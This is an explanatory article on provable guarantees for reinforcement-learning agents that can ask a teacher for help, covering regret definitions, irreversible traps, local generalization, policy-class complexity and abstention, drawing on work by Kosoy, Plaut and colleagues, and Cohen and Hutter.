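# Guarantees for learning agents that can defer to a teacher

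## What the guarantees measure

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to behave by acting and observing what follows. At each step the agent is in some state, which includes everything about its situation that affects what happens next. It picks an action, receives a numerical reward, and moves to a new state. At first it does not know where its actions lead. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent's task is to find a policy that earns a lot of reward. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

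Most learning algorithms find a good policy by trying things out. This works badly where one action can do permanent damage. A robot that drives into a stairwell, for example, has no later steps in which to use what it learned. One remedy is to give the agent an extra action that hands the choice to a teacher who knows the environment better. The teacher may be a person or another program, and papers also call it an advisor, mentor, expert or demonstrator. Handing over a decision is called deferring, asking or querying. An agent that deferred at every step would make no decisions of its own, so the aim is an agent that defers less and less often and still avoids the damage. Researchers have proved that some agents manage this under stated assumptions. The proofs bound a few quantities, and bounds that look alike can guarantee very different things.

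### One step with a teacher

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) divides each step into three parts. First, the environment produces a state, and the teacher's policy determines what the teacher would do there, whether or not the agent sees it. Second, the agent observes the state and decides whether to ask. Third, the agent acts, having seen the teacher's action only if it asked. The agent is never reset to its starting state.

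When the agent defers to the teacher, it sees the correct answer before it acts, in time to prevent a mistake. In the standard theory of learning from occasional feedback, the agent acts first, so the answer can only improve later decisions.

Papers differ in what the teacher does when the agent defers. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the teacher acts in the agent's place, and the agent then sees the teacher's action and the resulting state. In the protocol of Plaut and colleagues, the teacher only names an action, and the agent can take a different one. Their algorithm asks the teacher in unfamiliar states and takes the action the teacher names. It also asks occasionally, at random, in familiar states, but there it takes its own chosen action whatever the answer and uses the answer only to improve its predictions of the teacher.

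A single request for help can also cover many steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes a 2019 algorithm by Maillard and colleagues that asks for rollouts, sequences of many steps played out from the current state. The agent then sees where a whole course of action leads, and one request may stand for hundreds of decisions. A bound on the number of requests therefore means little unless we know how much help each request includes.

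In these designs, the agent decides when it needs help. A teacher can instead step in without being asked, or work alongside the agent all the time. In *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, Rosenstein and Barto run an existing controller in parallel with the learner, both to teach it good actions and to protect it. Such a teacher must monitor the agent constantly, and the number of questions doesn't measure that effort.

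The papers also differ in what the agent observes of its rewards. Kosoy's agent receives a reward that depends on the state. The agents in both papers by Plaut and co-authors never observe rewards and learn only from the teacher's answers. The 2024 paper explains that its payoffs are chances of avoiding disaster, and in the real world one can see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. A benefit of this setup is that the rewards cannot influence what the agent does, so a single run satisfies the bound for every reward function that meets the assumptions.

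### Regret, questions and sample complexity

Regret is the total reward a stated comparison policy would have earned minus the total reward the agent earned while learning. If the comparison policy would have earned 900 points over 1,000 steps and the agent earned 840, the regret is 60. Regret includes everything the agent lost through ignorance, including losses in the first few steps.

Sample complexity is the number of steps, episodes or questions an agent needs to reach a stated quality with a stated probability. For example, a guarantee might state that after 50,000 steps, with probability 95%, the agent has a policy within 1% of the best. Such a guarantee need not limit the agent's losses during those 50,000 steps. This is acceptable in a simulator, or wherever someone resets the agent after each attempt. For an agent with a single attempt, regret is more informative, because a good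 final policy has little value if the agent has already destroyed itself.

Papers on deferring also report how many questions the agent asks. Either regret or the question count is easy to keep small if the other is ignored. An agent that always asks and obeys has zero regret against the teacher because it gets exactly the same reward, but it asks a question at every step. An agent that never asks may end up in the stairwell. One could combine the two numbers by subtracting, say, five points of reward per question. Plaut and colleagues keep them separate because it is unclear how large that penalty should be, and they require both to grow more slowly than the number of steps.

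An agent that always asks the teacher can still do worse than the best possible policy. Kosoy gives an example in which every action is safe, some actions earn more reward than others, and the teacher picks at random. An agent that always copies this teacher loses a fixed share of the available reward.

The number of questions is also an incomplete measure of a human teacher's effort. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, by Amir, Kamar and colleagues, separately counts the pieces of advice the teacher gives, the states the teacher has to look at, and how long the teaching lasts. In its Pac-Man experiments, one strategy in which the teacher watched and corrected only important mistakes needed attention over 90 games, while correcting every mistake until the advice budget ran out took 10 games. The length of the teaching period matters a good deal when an expert has to come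 to the laboratory, but hardly at all when the teacher would be sitting in the car anyway.

Regret bounds also differ in what they average over. Regret is normally an expected value, so a regret of 1,000 points out of 100,000 may describe an agent that reliably loses 1%, or one with a 1% chance of losing everything on its first move. Some bounds also average over environments. Kosoy's main theorem bounds the average over a finite list of candidate environments, and the resulting bound for the worst environment on the list is larger by a factor equal to the list's length. Plaut and colleagues bound the worst case over all environments and teachers that satisfy their assumptions.

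### Regret against whom, and from where

Kosoy compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment, with both starting from the same initial state. This is the most demanding comparison in use, because the agent may have to outperform its teacher.

Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with the teacher, again from the same initial state. They subtract the agent's expected total over T steps from the teacher's expected total over a separate run of T steps. If the teacher is optimal, this agrees with Kosoy's comparison. If the teacher earns 0.8 points per step where 1 is possible, an agent that matches the teacher still earns 0.2 points per step less than the best policy.

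A weaker comparison uses what the teacher, or the best policy, would earn in the states the agent actually reached. It does not account for whether a better policy would have reached better states.

An example that Plaut and colleagues call "Heaven or Hell" shows how much regret measured from the agent's own states leaves out. The agent has two actions at the first step. One leads to Heaven, a state that gives 1 point at every later step, and the other leads to Hell, a state that gives none. The agent can't leave either state. Suppose both actions earn the same reward at the first step, and the teacher goes to Heaven while the agent goes to Hell. Over 1,000 steps, the agent's regret against the teacher from the start is 999. Measured from the agent's own states, its regret is 0, because no action in Hell earns any points and so the agent does as well there as anyone could.

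A short piece of algebra from the same paper locates the missing 999 points. Write s′ₜ for the teacher's state at step t, sₜ and aₜ for the agent's state and action, π for the teacher's policy and r for the reward. In expectation, the regret from the start is

Σ r(s′ₜ, π(s′ₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ).

Adding and subtracting what the teacher's actions would have paid in the agent's states, Σ r(sₜ, π(sₜ)), splits this into

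[Σ r(s′ₜ, π(s′ₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, π(sₜ))] + [Σ r(sₜ, π(sₜ)) − Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)].

The left bracket measures how much worse the agent's states are, and the right bracket measures how much worse its actions are in those states. A comparison along the agent's own path includes only the right bracket. In Heaven or Hell, the whole loss is in the left bracket.

The same omission can occur in work that divides time into episodes. Kosoy describes a common definition in which each episode's regret compares the agent with an optimal policy that starts that episode from wherever the agent's earlier actions have led. With episodes of ten steps, the agent in Hell loses nine points in its first episode and none afterwards. An algorithm can therefore fall into a trap, a state from which it can never regain the lost long-run reward, and still have a respectable regret bound. The definition of regret is thus the first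 thing to check in a claim about a safe learner. This definition is harmless if someone actually resets the agent between episodes.

### Averages and totals

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the horizon T, the number of steps over which the agent is judged. The average regret per step then goes to zero as T grows, although the total may keep growing. Regret is subconstant if the total also goes to zero.

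A sublinear bound is a good result for ordinary rewards, but it can be nearly useless for the risk of disaster. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying itself at each step, while its teacher has none. The average shortfall per step is only 0.0001, but the agent's chance of surviving 100,000 steps is 0.9999^100,000, or about 0.005%. To have a 99% chance of surviving that long, it would need a risk per step of about 1 in 10 million.

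When the individual risks are small, the chance of surviving the whole run depends almost entirely on their sum. If they add up to c, that chance is about e^(−c), which is 37% for a sum of 1 and 99% for a sum of 0.01. The table compares two illustrative rates, with total risk growing as the square root of T in one case and shrinking as T^(−1/4) in the other.

| Horizon T | Total risk √T | Average per step | Total risk T^(−1/4) | Chance of survival with T^(−1/4) |
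|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99% |

In the √T case the average improves with every row, and the agent is practically certain to destroy itself in all of them.

This is why Plaut and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, replaced the usual sum of rewards with a product. Let μₜ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through the whole run is then

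μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T,

and the regret is the teacher's product minus the agent's. Because each factor is conditional on survival so far, the formula does not require the risks at different steps to be independent. The goal is subconstant regret, so that over a long enough horizon the agent avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the teacher would.

This guarantee is less reassuring when the teacher is unlikely to survive. If the teacher survives with probability 1% and the agent with probability 0.01%, the difference is less than 0.01, although the agent's chance is a hundred times smaller. The 2025 paper instead takes the difference between the logarithms of the two products, which is about 4.6 in this case. This requires every μₜ to be nonzero, since the logarithm of zero is undefined. Like the weak comparison above, both versions evaluate the teacher in the agent's own states. That is less of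 a problem here because the payoff at each step is the chance of avoiding ruin, so a dangerous action lowers the agent's payoff at the step when the agent takes it.

Subconstant regret approaches zero as T grows, where T is the length of run the agent is designed for, not the number of steps elapsed. Within a single run, regret cannot fall if the teacher is optimal, because the agent can never do better than the teacher. But agents designed for different run lengths behave differently. In the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues, an agent built for a million steps treats fewer states as familiar than one built for ten thousand, so it asks for help more readily.

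A product of survival chances doesn't measure useful work, so an agent that stayed safe and did nothing useful would score perfectly. A theorem in the 2025 paper connects survival to reward. Under its assumptions, if an algorithm's total shortfall in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, added up over the steps, is always at most R, then its regret in ordinary reward, measured against the teacher from the start, is at most (T+1) × R. The factor of T+1 is plausible because in Heaven or Hell, where one early mistake can lose the reward of the entire run, an agent that goes to Hell with probability p has an expected regret of p × (T − 1). This regret is sublinear only if p goes to zero as the run gets longer.

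Some papers use discounting instead of a fixed horizon. They weight the reward at step n by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The effective horizon is 1/(1−γ), so γ = 0.9999 corresponds to roughly 10,000 steps. Kosoy multiplies the discounted sum by 1−γ, which keeps the total between 0 and 1 and makes the regret behave like an average per step. The aim is for this regret to go to zero as γ approaches 1. A discounted guarantee offers little protection against disasters far beyond the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9999, an agent that has earned full reward and destroys itself at step 50,000 loses only about 0.7% of the possible total.

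### From asking for help to regret bounds

Work on teachers for reinforcement learners goes back at least to *A Teaching Method for Reinforcement Learning* (Clouse and Utgoff, 1992). Kosoy traces the setting in which the agent itself requests an action to Clouse, who called it "ask for help". For this setting, Amir and colleagues cite Clouse's 1996 dissertation at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. As they describe the method, the learner estimates how much reward each action will bring and asks for help when the estimates for the available actions are close together. It then takes the advised action and learns from the result as it would from any other. Because the agent asks only when it is undecided, it will not ask when it is confidently wrong about a dangerous action, and the method came with no regret bound to limit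 the damage.

*Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) gave theoretical results for a system that uses the teacher's demonstrations only for what the agent cannot learn efficiently alone. When Kosoy published a regret bound for an agent that defers in an environment with traps, she knew of no earlier bound in such a setting. Plaut and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025 and found only two papers that had used outside help to bound regret on reward in environments with irreversible actions: Kosoy's and one by Maillard and colleagues from the same year. Both assume a finite number of states. In 2024, Plaut and colleagues posed as an open problem whether regret and the number of questions can both be sublinear when the agent has only one attempt and some actions are irreversible. Their 2025 paper shows that both can, even with infinitely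 many states, provided that the agent knows a suitable class of policies containing the teacher's and that the teacher's action in one state is nearly as good in a similar one.

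## Decide whether the agent needs help

Using a teacher takes time and money, so it is worth checking first whether the agent could learn safely without one. In some environments, no algorithm can learn safely without a teacher.

### A choice that no unaided agent can get right

In a small example from Kosoy, an agent has two actions, a and b. In one environment, it earns 1 point per step as long as it takes a. If it ever takes b, it moves to a trap state, where it earns 0 points per step forever, whatever it does. In a second environment, the roles of a and b are swapped. The agent does not know which environment it is in.

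Every unaided algorithm has linear regret in at least one of these environments. Kosoy states this without a detailed proof, but the proof is short. The starting state looks the same in both environments, so the agent's first choice cannot depend on which one it is in. Let p be the probability that it starts with a, and suppose that a fatal action earns nothing. In the first environment, the best policy earns T points over T steps, while the agent earns 0 with probability 1 − p, so its regret is at least (1 − p)T. Likewise, its regret in the second environment is at least pT. The two bounds add to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. Over 1,000 steps, the agent loses at least 500 points on average in one of the two environments.

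A good guess reduces the agent's expected regret, but the regret still grows linearly with T. If the designer is 99% sure that a is the safe action, the agent should take a, and its regret averaged over the designer's uncertainty is 1% of T, because it has a 1% chance of losing everything. With a teacher who avoids the trap, the agent asks once, at the first step, and has zero regret from then on.

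Kosoy concludes that the agent needs some prior knowledge about the environment. The designer can write this knowledge down as a formal specification or let the agent consult a person while it learns. Kosoy finds the second option more attractive because much of what people know about a task is complex, partly intuitive and hard to formalise.

### Resets and reachable states

Most reinforcement learning theory rests on assumptions that exclude this example, often that someone returns the agent to its starting state after each episode. With episodes of ten steps, an agent in Kosoy's example loses at most ten points before it knows which action to take.

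Another common assumption is that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) describes the usual version, called ergodicity, which means that for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other with probability 1. The agent then loses only the time it takes to recover from a mistake. In simpler models, where the agent's actions don't affect the situations it meets later, it is enough to assume that no single action can cause more than a fixed amount of loss.

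A designer can rely on these assumptions in a simulator or a board game, where they hold, and perhaps for a robot arm in a cage if technicians are willing to replace whatever it breaks. Kosoy considers them unacceptable for controlling a spacecraft or performing surgery, unless a simulation captures everything that matters about the real task. Training with resets also does not guarantee that the agent will behave well afterwards. Plaut and colleagues argue that sufficiently general agents will inevitably meet new situations outside the laboratory, and that learned models often behave unpredictably in them.

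Cohen and colleagues point out that an algorithm designed for one kind of measurement noise often does only slightly worse with another, but an algorithm designed for ergodic environments may fail catastrophically in a real one. Many such algorithms explore by occasionally taking a random action. Suppose an agent does this on 1% of its steps and has ten actions to choose from, one of them fatal. At each step, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of randomly taking the fatal action, so its chance of surviving 5,000 steps is below 1%.

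### Agents that must try everything

A more modest goal lets the agent lose a lot at first, as long as it eventually behaves optimally. Cohen and colleagues proved that even this goal is dangerous if the agent must reach it in every possible environment.

They study a property called strong asymptotic optimality. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the value of a policy is the average reward it can expect from now on, with later steps discounted. Write V*(h) for the best possible value after a history h, and V(h) for the value of the agent's own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if

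V*(h) − V(h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history gets longer, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Both values start from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent in a trap meets the definition easily, as in Heaven or Hell. This makes the property much weaker than sublinear regret from the start.

According to Cohen and colleagues' theorem, every event will then, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. For example, the agent's destruction is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps coming up in which a certain fixed-length course of action would destroy the agent with at least some fixed probability. If its destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose a great many abilities before it could no longer destroy itself.

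The proof shows that the agent must try everything over and over. Suppose it tries some course of action seven times and then never again, although the opportunity keeps coming up. Its observations don't rule out an environment that behaves the same way until an eighth attempt and then gives the maximum reward forever. In that environment, the best possible value is 1 at every new opportunity, and the agent keeps passing it up. This contradicts the assumption that the agent is optimal in every environment. So it must make an eighth attempt, and by the same argument a ninth, without end. If each attempt has a 10% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 50 attempts is about 0.5%, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

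The theorem relies on what Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven Assumption, that the true environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever. An agent that had found such a reward could safely stop exploring. They add that the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even where this assumption fails. The theorem also doesn't specify when the disaster happens, so an agent could still survive for the ten years its designer cares about.

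A designer can most easily drop the requirement that the agent do well in every computable environment. The theorem no longer applies if the designer can rule out the environment where the eighth attempt gives a reward forever. The designer can also let the agent weigh the possible environments by their probability and stop exploring when it no longer seems worthwhile. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a discount factor of 0.9. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that the date never comes. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever give a reward falls to 1/103, and another attempt is worth less than 0.5. Such an agent may never find the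 better action. Its safety also depends on its prior probabilities, because it will take a fatal action that it considers unlikely to be fatal. Cohen and colleagues instead propose an agent that leaves its exploration to a teacher.

### Local generalization

In Kosoy's example, one question is enough because the agent faces the same choice at every step. A medical program will almost never see the same X-ray twice. It needs some basis for applying the teacher's answer about one image to the next, or it will have to ask about every image.

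Plaut and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, call their version of this assumption local generalization. An input is everything the agent observes at a step, written as a list of numbers. Let π(x) be the teacher's action for input x, and let μₜ(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t if the agent takes action y. The assumption is that some fixed number L satisfies

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

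for all inputs x and x′ and all steps t, where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. The left side is the difference it makes at x to use the action the teacher would choose at x′. If L is 0.5 and the inputs are 0.01 apart, borrowing the answer costs at most 0.005 in the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Their own example is an X-ray with a 3 mm spot that a doctor can safely ignore. A spot of 3.1 mm that is otherwise the same is then probably harmless too.

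The teacher's action may still change abruptly. A doctor can operate on every tumour above a certain size and on none below it, and the inequality can hold if both choices are about equally good for tumours near that size. The inequality fails if a tiny difference in the input decides which action is fatal. A cliff edge is a borderline case, where the inequality can hold with a large L, but the agent can then reuse an answer only from an input very close to the current one.

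Local generalization holds for a teacher who always chooses the best action if the payoff of each fixed action changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose the agent is at x and uses the teacher's action for x′. That action's payoff at x is lower than its payoff at x′ by at most L times the distance. At x′, it does at least as well as the teacher's action for x, whose payoff there is lower than its payoff at x by at most L times the distance. The agent therefore loses at most 2L times the distance, so local generalization holds with the constant 2L. The argument does not work for a teacher who makes mistakes. A tired radiologist may judge two nearly identical images differently, and one of the two answers may be dangerous for both images.

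The method also depends on how the designer measures distance. If a patient moves slightly between two X-rays, nearly every pixel changes but the diagnosis does not. The algorithm in the 2024 paper uses the inputs only to compute distances, so a designer can replace the raw distance with another score of how unfamiliar an input is, as long as the inequality holds for that score.

Another theorem in the same paper shows what goes wrong without local generalization. Inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The teacher takes action 1 inside one short interval and action 0 everywhere else, and any action that differs from the teacher's is fatal. Suppose the agent runs for a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, and the teacher's interval is one of about 31,600 equal sections, chosen at random. The questions reach at most 1,000 sections, so the agent has at most a 3.2% chance of finding the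 interval. If it doesn't find it, it can take action 0 in every section it hasn't asked about, but about 32 inputs can be expected to land in the interval, where action 0 is fatal. Or it can take action 1 somewhere and almost certainly pick the wrong section. Either way, it has about a 97% chance of a fatal mistake, even though the teacher's rule is very simple. With longer runs, this probability approaches 100% for any agent whose number of questions grows more slowly than the number of steps.

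### How complicated the teacher's policy may be

Besides local generalization, the agent needs to know a policy class (a set of policies) that contains the teacher's policy, and the class must not be too rich. Learning theory has two standard measures of richness, and both are easiest to see with thresholds. In this example, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a threshold is a policy that takes action 1 if the input is at least some cutoff c and action 0 otherwise.

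The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible assignment of the two actions. Thresholds can produce both actions on a single input. At 0.4, for example, a cutoff of 0.3 gives action 1 and a cutoff of 0.5 gives action 0. But thresholds cannot produce action 1 on a smaller input and action 0 on a larger one, such as 0.4 and 0.6, so their VC dimension is 1.

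The Littlestone dimension measures how hard the class is to learn when an opponent chooses the inputs and the correct answers. In each round, the opponent shows the learner an input, the learner predicts the teacher's action, and the opponent reveals the correct answer. The opponent can choose any answers, as long as at least one policy in the class agrees with all of them. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that the opponent can force on every deterministic learner.

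The opponent can force any number of mistakes on thresholds. It starts with the input 0.5. If the learner predicts 1, the opponent answers 0, so the cutoff must be above 0.5, and the next input is 0.75. If the learner then predicts 0, the opponent answers 1, so the cutoff is between 0.5 and 0.75, and the next input is 0.625. Each answer halves the interval that contains the cutoff, and the interval can always be halved again, so the learner is wrong every time and the Littlestone dimension of thresholds is infinite.

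According to a classical result that Plaut and colleagues cite, a learner who sees the correct answer after every step can achieve sublinear regret against such an opponent exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. This is a severe condition if it excludes a rule as simple as a threshold. Few environments are this hostile, however, so the usual alternative limits how precisely the opponent can aim. The opponent chooses a probability distribution at each step, and chance picks the input from it. The distribution D is σ-smooth if, for every set S of inputs,

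D(S) ≤ U(S)/σ,

where U is the uniform distribution. With σ = 0.1, no region can be more than ten times as likely as it would be under uniform sampling.

Thresholds are easy to learn when inputs are σ-smooth. Once the learner has narrowed the cutoff to an interval of width 0.001, the opponent can force a mistake only with an input in that interval, and with σ = 0.1 the chance of this is at most 1% per step. More generally, a finite VC dimension is enough for sublinear regret on σ-smooth inputs.

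Which of these conditions a designer should choose depends on where the inputs come from. A program that strangers will try to trick needs a class with finite Littlestone dimension. For a vehicle in ordinary traffic, it may be fair to assume smooth inputs. But smoothness relative to the uniform distribution requires every single exact input to have probability zero, so a parked robot whose sensors keep returning identical numbers violates the assumption.

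Local generalization can sometimes make up for an infinite Littlestone dimension. The 2024 paper includes an algorithm that works even if an opponent chooses every input, for policies that take inputs on a line and switch between actions only a limited number of times. The opponent can still force mistakes near the switching points, but there the wrong action is nearly as good as the right one. Plaut and colleagues left open whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against such an opponent.

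### Disaster with a perfect teacher nearby

Theorem 4.1 of the 2024 paper shows that if local generalization holds but the teacher's policy can be anything, any algorithm that asks sublinearly many questions has unbounded regret in the worst case. A corollary shows that even if the teacher is certain to avoid catastrophe, the agent either asks at a constant rate forever or is almost certain to cause a disaster.

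The construction again divides the line from 0 to 1 into equal sections, this time f of them. In each section, a coin flip decides which of two actions is right. The right action has a payoff of 1, which means it is perfectly safe. The wrong action is also perfectly safe at the edges of the section but gets steadily worse towards the middle, where its payoff is 1 − L/(2f). The loss is never more than L times the distance to the nearest edge, so local generalization holds. Because both actions are equally good at every edge, each section can have its own right answer, and the agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one. The inputs are uniformly random and the payoffs never change, so the result does not depend on an adversary.

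Let g be the number of questions. The agent learns the right action in at most g sections and has to guess in the rest, where it is wrong about half the time. If there are as many sections as steps, the losses are too small to matter much. Even an agent that was wrong at every step would survive with a probability of at least about e^(−L/2), which is 61% for L = 1. If there are too few sections, the agent could ask about all of them. Plaut and colleagues therefore set the number of sections, f, close to √(gT), which is much larger than g and much smaller than T.

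The average loss from a wrong action is L/(4f), half the loss at the middle of a section. Over T steps with half of the guesses wrong, the individual risks add up to roughly

T × ½ × L/(4f) = (L/8) × √(T/g).

If g grows more slowly than T, this sum grows without limit, and the chance of surviving the whole run goes to zero. The table shows the result for L = 1 and an agent that asks √T questions, after allowing for the sections where it knows the answer.

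| Steps T | Questions g | Sections f | Sum of the risks | Agent's chance of survival | Teacher's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 3.8 | about 2% | 100% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 12.4 | about 0.0004% | 100% |

Each mistake in the second row lowers the agent's chance of survival by at most one in two million, but the agent dies because it makes nearly 50 million of them. The policies in this construction have a VC dimension of f, which grows with the length of the run, so no class of finite VC dimension contains them all. The 2024 paper gives an algorithm that avoids catastrophe with sublinearly many questions if local generalization holds and the class has either finite Littlestone dimension or finite VC dimension with σ-smooth inputs. Plaut and colleagues later extended the approach to MDPs with irreversible actions. An agent with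 a finite list of candidate environments, like Kosoy's, doesn't need local generalization, because each answer helps it eliminate candidates.

### Abstaining when no teacher is available

Sometimes there is no teacher to ask, or there are too many agents for the teachers available. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can decline to act. At each step, the agent observes an input x, a list of n numbers, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining always earns 0. Committing means following an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent sees a noisy version of the reward only if it commits.

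The existing policy works well on familiar inputs. Liaw and Plaut place the most familiar input at the origin, where committing has a positive reward, and measure how unfamiliar an input x is by its distance ‖x‖ from the origin. They assume that the reward for committing changes by at most L per unit of distance. Regret compares the agent with the better of the two actions for each input. This comparison misses no later effects, because the agent's actions don't affect which inputs come next. The model has no traps and represents irreparable damage as a very large negative reward.

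The paper's first impossibility result concerns agents that explore without looking at the input. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action once. Suppose inputs are independent and their average distance from the origin is infinite, as happens when the chance of a distance above d is 1/d for every d ≥ 1. Let the reward for committing be 1 − L‖x‖. An agent that always commits at the first step has an expected regret of at least L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite. Abstaining for the first hundred steps and then committing regardless of the input doesn't help. If the average distance is finite, this argument gives only a finite loss, though it may be very large.

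The second result shows that caution can fail too. Suppose every input in a run of T steps is at distance T from the origin. The reward for committing is either 1 everywhere or 1 − L‖x‖. The two functions are equal at the origin, and the agent cannot tell which one applies until it commits. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, committing once loses 999 points under the second function, while never committing forgoes 1,000 points under the first. As in Kosoy's example, every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two cases.

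Liaw and Plaut give a cautious algorithm that falls between these extremes. It defines a trusted region around the origin and abstains outside it. Inside, it commits unless its observations already show that committing is harmful. Committing at distance R from the origin loses less than L × R, because the reward is positive at the origin and falls by at most L per unit of distance. With L = 2 and a radius of 5, no single mistake in the trusted region loses more than 10 points, apart from noise. The radius is larger for longer runs, so that the agent does not abstain forever on useful inputs that are moderately unfamiliar.

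The expected regret of this algorithm is sublinear when the inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution. A fixed distribution rules out the second impossibility result, where longer runs have more distant inputs. As the trusted region grows, a shrinking share of inputs falls outside it, and the agent loses at most 1 point each time it abstains on one. The bound gets worse if very unfamiliar inputs are common, and it grows exponentially with n. For example, if the agent has to test small regions separately and divides each measurement into ten ranges, two measurements give 100 regions and ten give 10 billion. The guarantee is therefore meaningful for a controller with a few sensor readings but hardly for one that works from camera images.

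The method also needs an action that is always safe. A program that reads X-rays can leave an image for later, but a car in fast traffic has no such option. Liaw and Plaut describe other algorithms that instead start from a policy known to satisfy the safety limits with some margin. If the harm from each step is also limited, the agent can use up that margin on exploration, though a smaller margin gives a worse bound. This suits a factory that may slightly exceed a pollution target on some days if it makes up for it on others, but not a setting where the first violation kills someone.

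### Which route to take

The results above suggest checking the following points in order.

1. If the agent cannot do lasting damage, or someone really will reset it at an acceptable cost, use an ordinary learning algorithm. A teacher may still save time. Make sure the reset covers everything the agent can harm, including people.
2. If you can write down in advance which actions are fatal in which situations, forbid them directly. The agent then has no need to learn about them.
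3. If the agent can always abstain safely, has only a few measurements to consider and starts with a policy that works on familiar inputs, it may not need a teacher. Check that its inputs are roughly independent and that harm increases gradually with unfamiliarity.
4. In the remaining cases, provide a teacher and decide how the agent will apply answers to new situations. It needs either a finite list of environments that includes the true one, or local generalization together with a limited policy class.
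5. If you can defend neither of these, plan for a teacher who answers questions at a steady rate for as long as the agent runs.

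## Check what the teacher must be able to do

A designer who has decided to use a teacher must then find one who meets the conditions of some theorem. Some theorems hold for any teacher but guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as the teacher. Others require a teacher who never makes a fatal mistake, and the agent can then become much better than the teacher. The conditions can't be ranked from weakest to strongest, because a theorem that requires little skill from the teacher may require the agent to know a good deal about how the teacher behaves.

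### Teachers of any quality

Plaut and colleagues (2025) set no minimum for how well the teacher performs. The teacher must follow one fixed policy that gives a single action for each state, and the agent must know a limited class of policies that includes the teacher's. Under local generalization, the agent then does nearly as well as the teacher would from the same starting state, so it may perform badly if the teacher does.

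Because this agent never observes rewards, it has no way to aim for better results than the teacher's. If the teacher always drives to the hospital by a route that takes 30 minutes, although another takes 20, nothing the agent observes would lead it to the faster route.

The teacher must always choose the same action in a given state, which rules out many people. The learning part of the algorithm relies on the assumption that some policy in the class agrees with all of the teacher's answers. A driver who usually stops at a certain kind of junction but drives on today for no visible reason breaks this assumption, even if both choices are harmless.

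Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow a teacher whose choices are random and depend on everything that has happened so far. Their agent needs only a countable list of candidate policies that includes the teacher's. The list can be infinite, as long as its entries can be numbered, and it could include every policy that a computer program could follow. The agent sees its rewards, so it may end up better than the teacher, but the theorem guarantees only that its policy's value will, in the long run, be at least about as high as the teacher's. Cohen and colleagues proved a similar result for Mentee, their agent that leaves exploration to a teacher.

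Both results compare the agent with the teacher starting from wherever the agent has ended up, so in the Heaven or Hell example, an agent in Hell would satisfy both. Protection against traps has to come from a separate theorem, which is useful only with a better teacher.

### Teachers who avoid what the agent must avoid

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. The designer chooses a class of events of limited complexity. A sufficiently cautious agent then has as high a probability as the designer wants of never being the first to cause any given event in that class. In that case, either the teacher causes the event first, while acting for the agent, or it never happens.

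The designer doesn't have to list these events. In a chemical plant, for example, the designer doesn't need to program a rule that the pressure in a certain tank must stay below 10 bar, as long as the teacher keeps it there. But if the teacher lets the pressure reach 11 bar even once, the event has a precedent, and the theorem no longer gives any assurance that the agent will avoid repeating it.

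The teacher doesn't have to recognise danger, either. Cohen and Hutter contrast their teacher with a supervisor who watches the agent and intervenes. The supervisor may not see that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the same person would never carry it out. For example, a cleaner who always uses one product at a time may not know that two of them together give off poisonous gas. This cleaner is a safe teacher but might not stop an agent that reaches for both bottles. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) likewise requires the teacher to know a safe action, not to recognise every catastrophic one.

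Their agent can have several teachers and doesn't need a model of how any of them behaves. Its regret against the best teacher is sublinear, again measured from the agent's own situation. When it acts on its own, it also never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event unless a teacher has caused it before.

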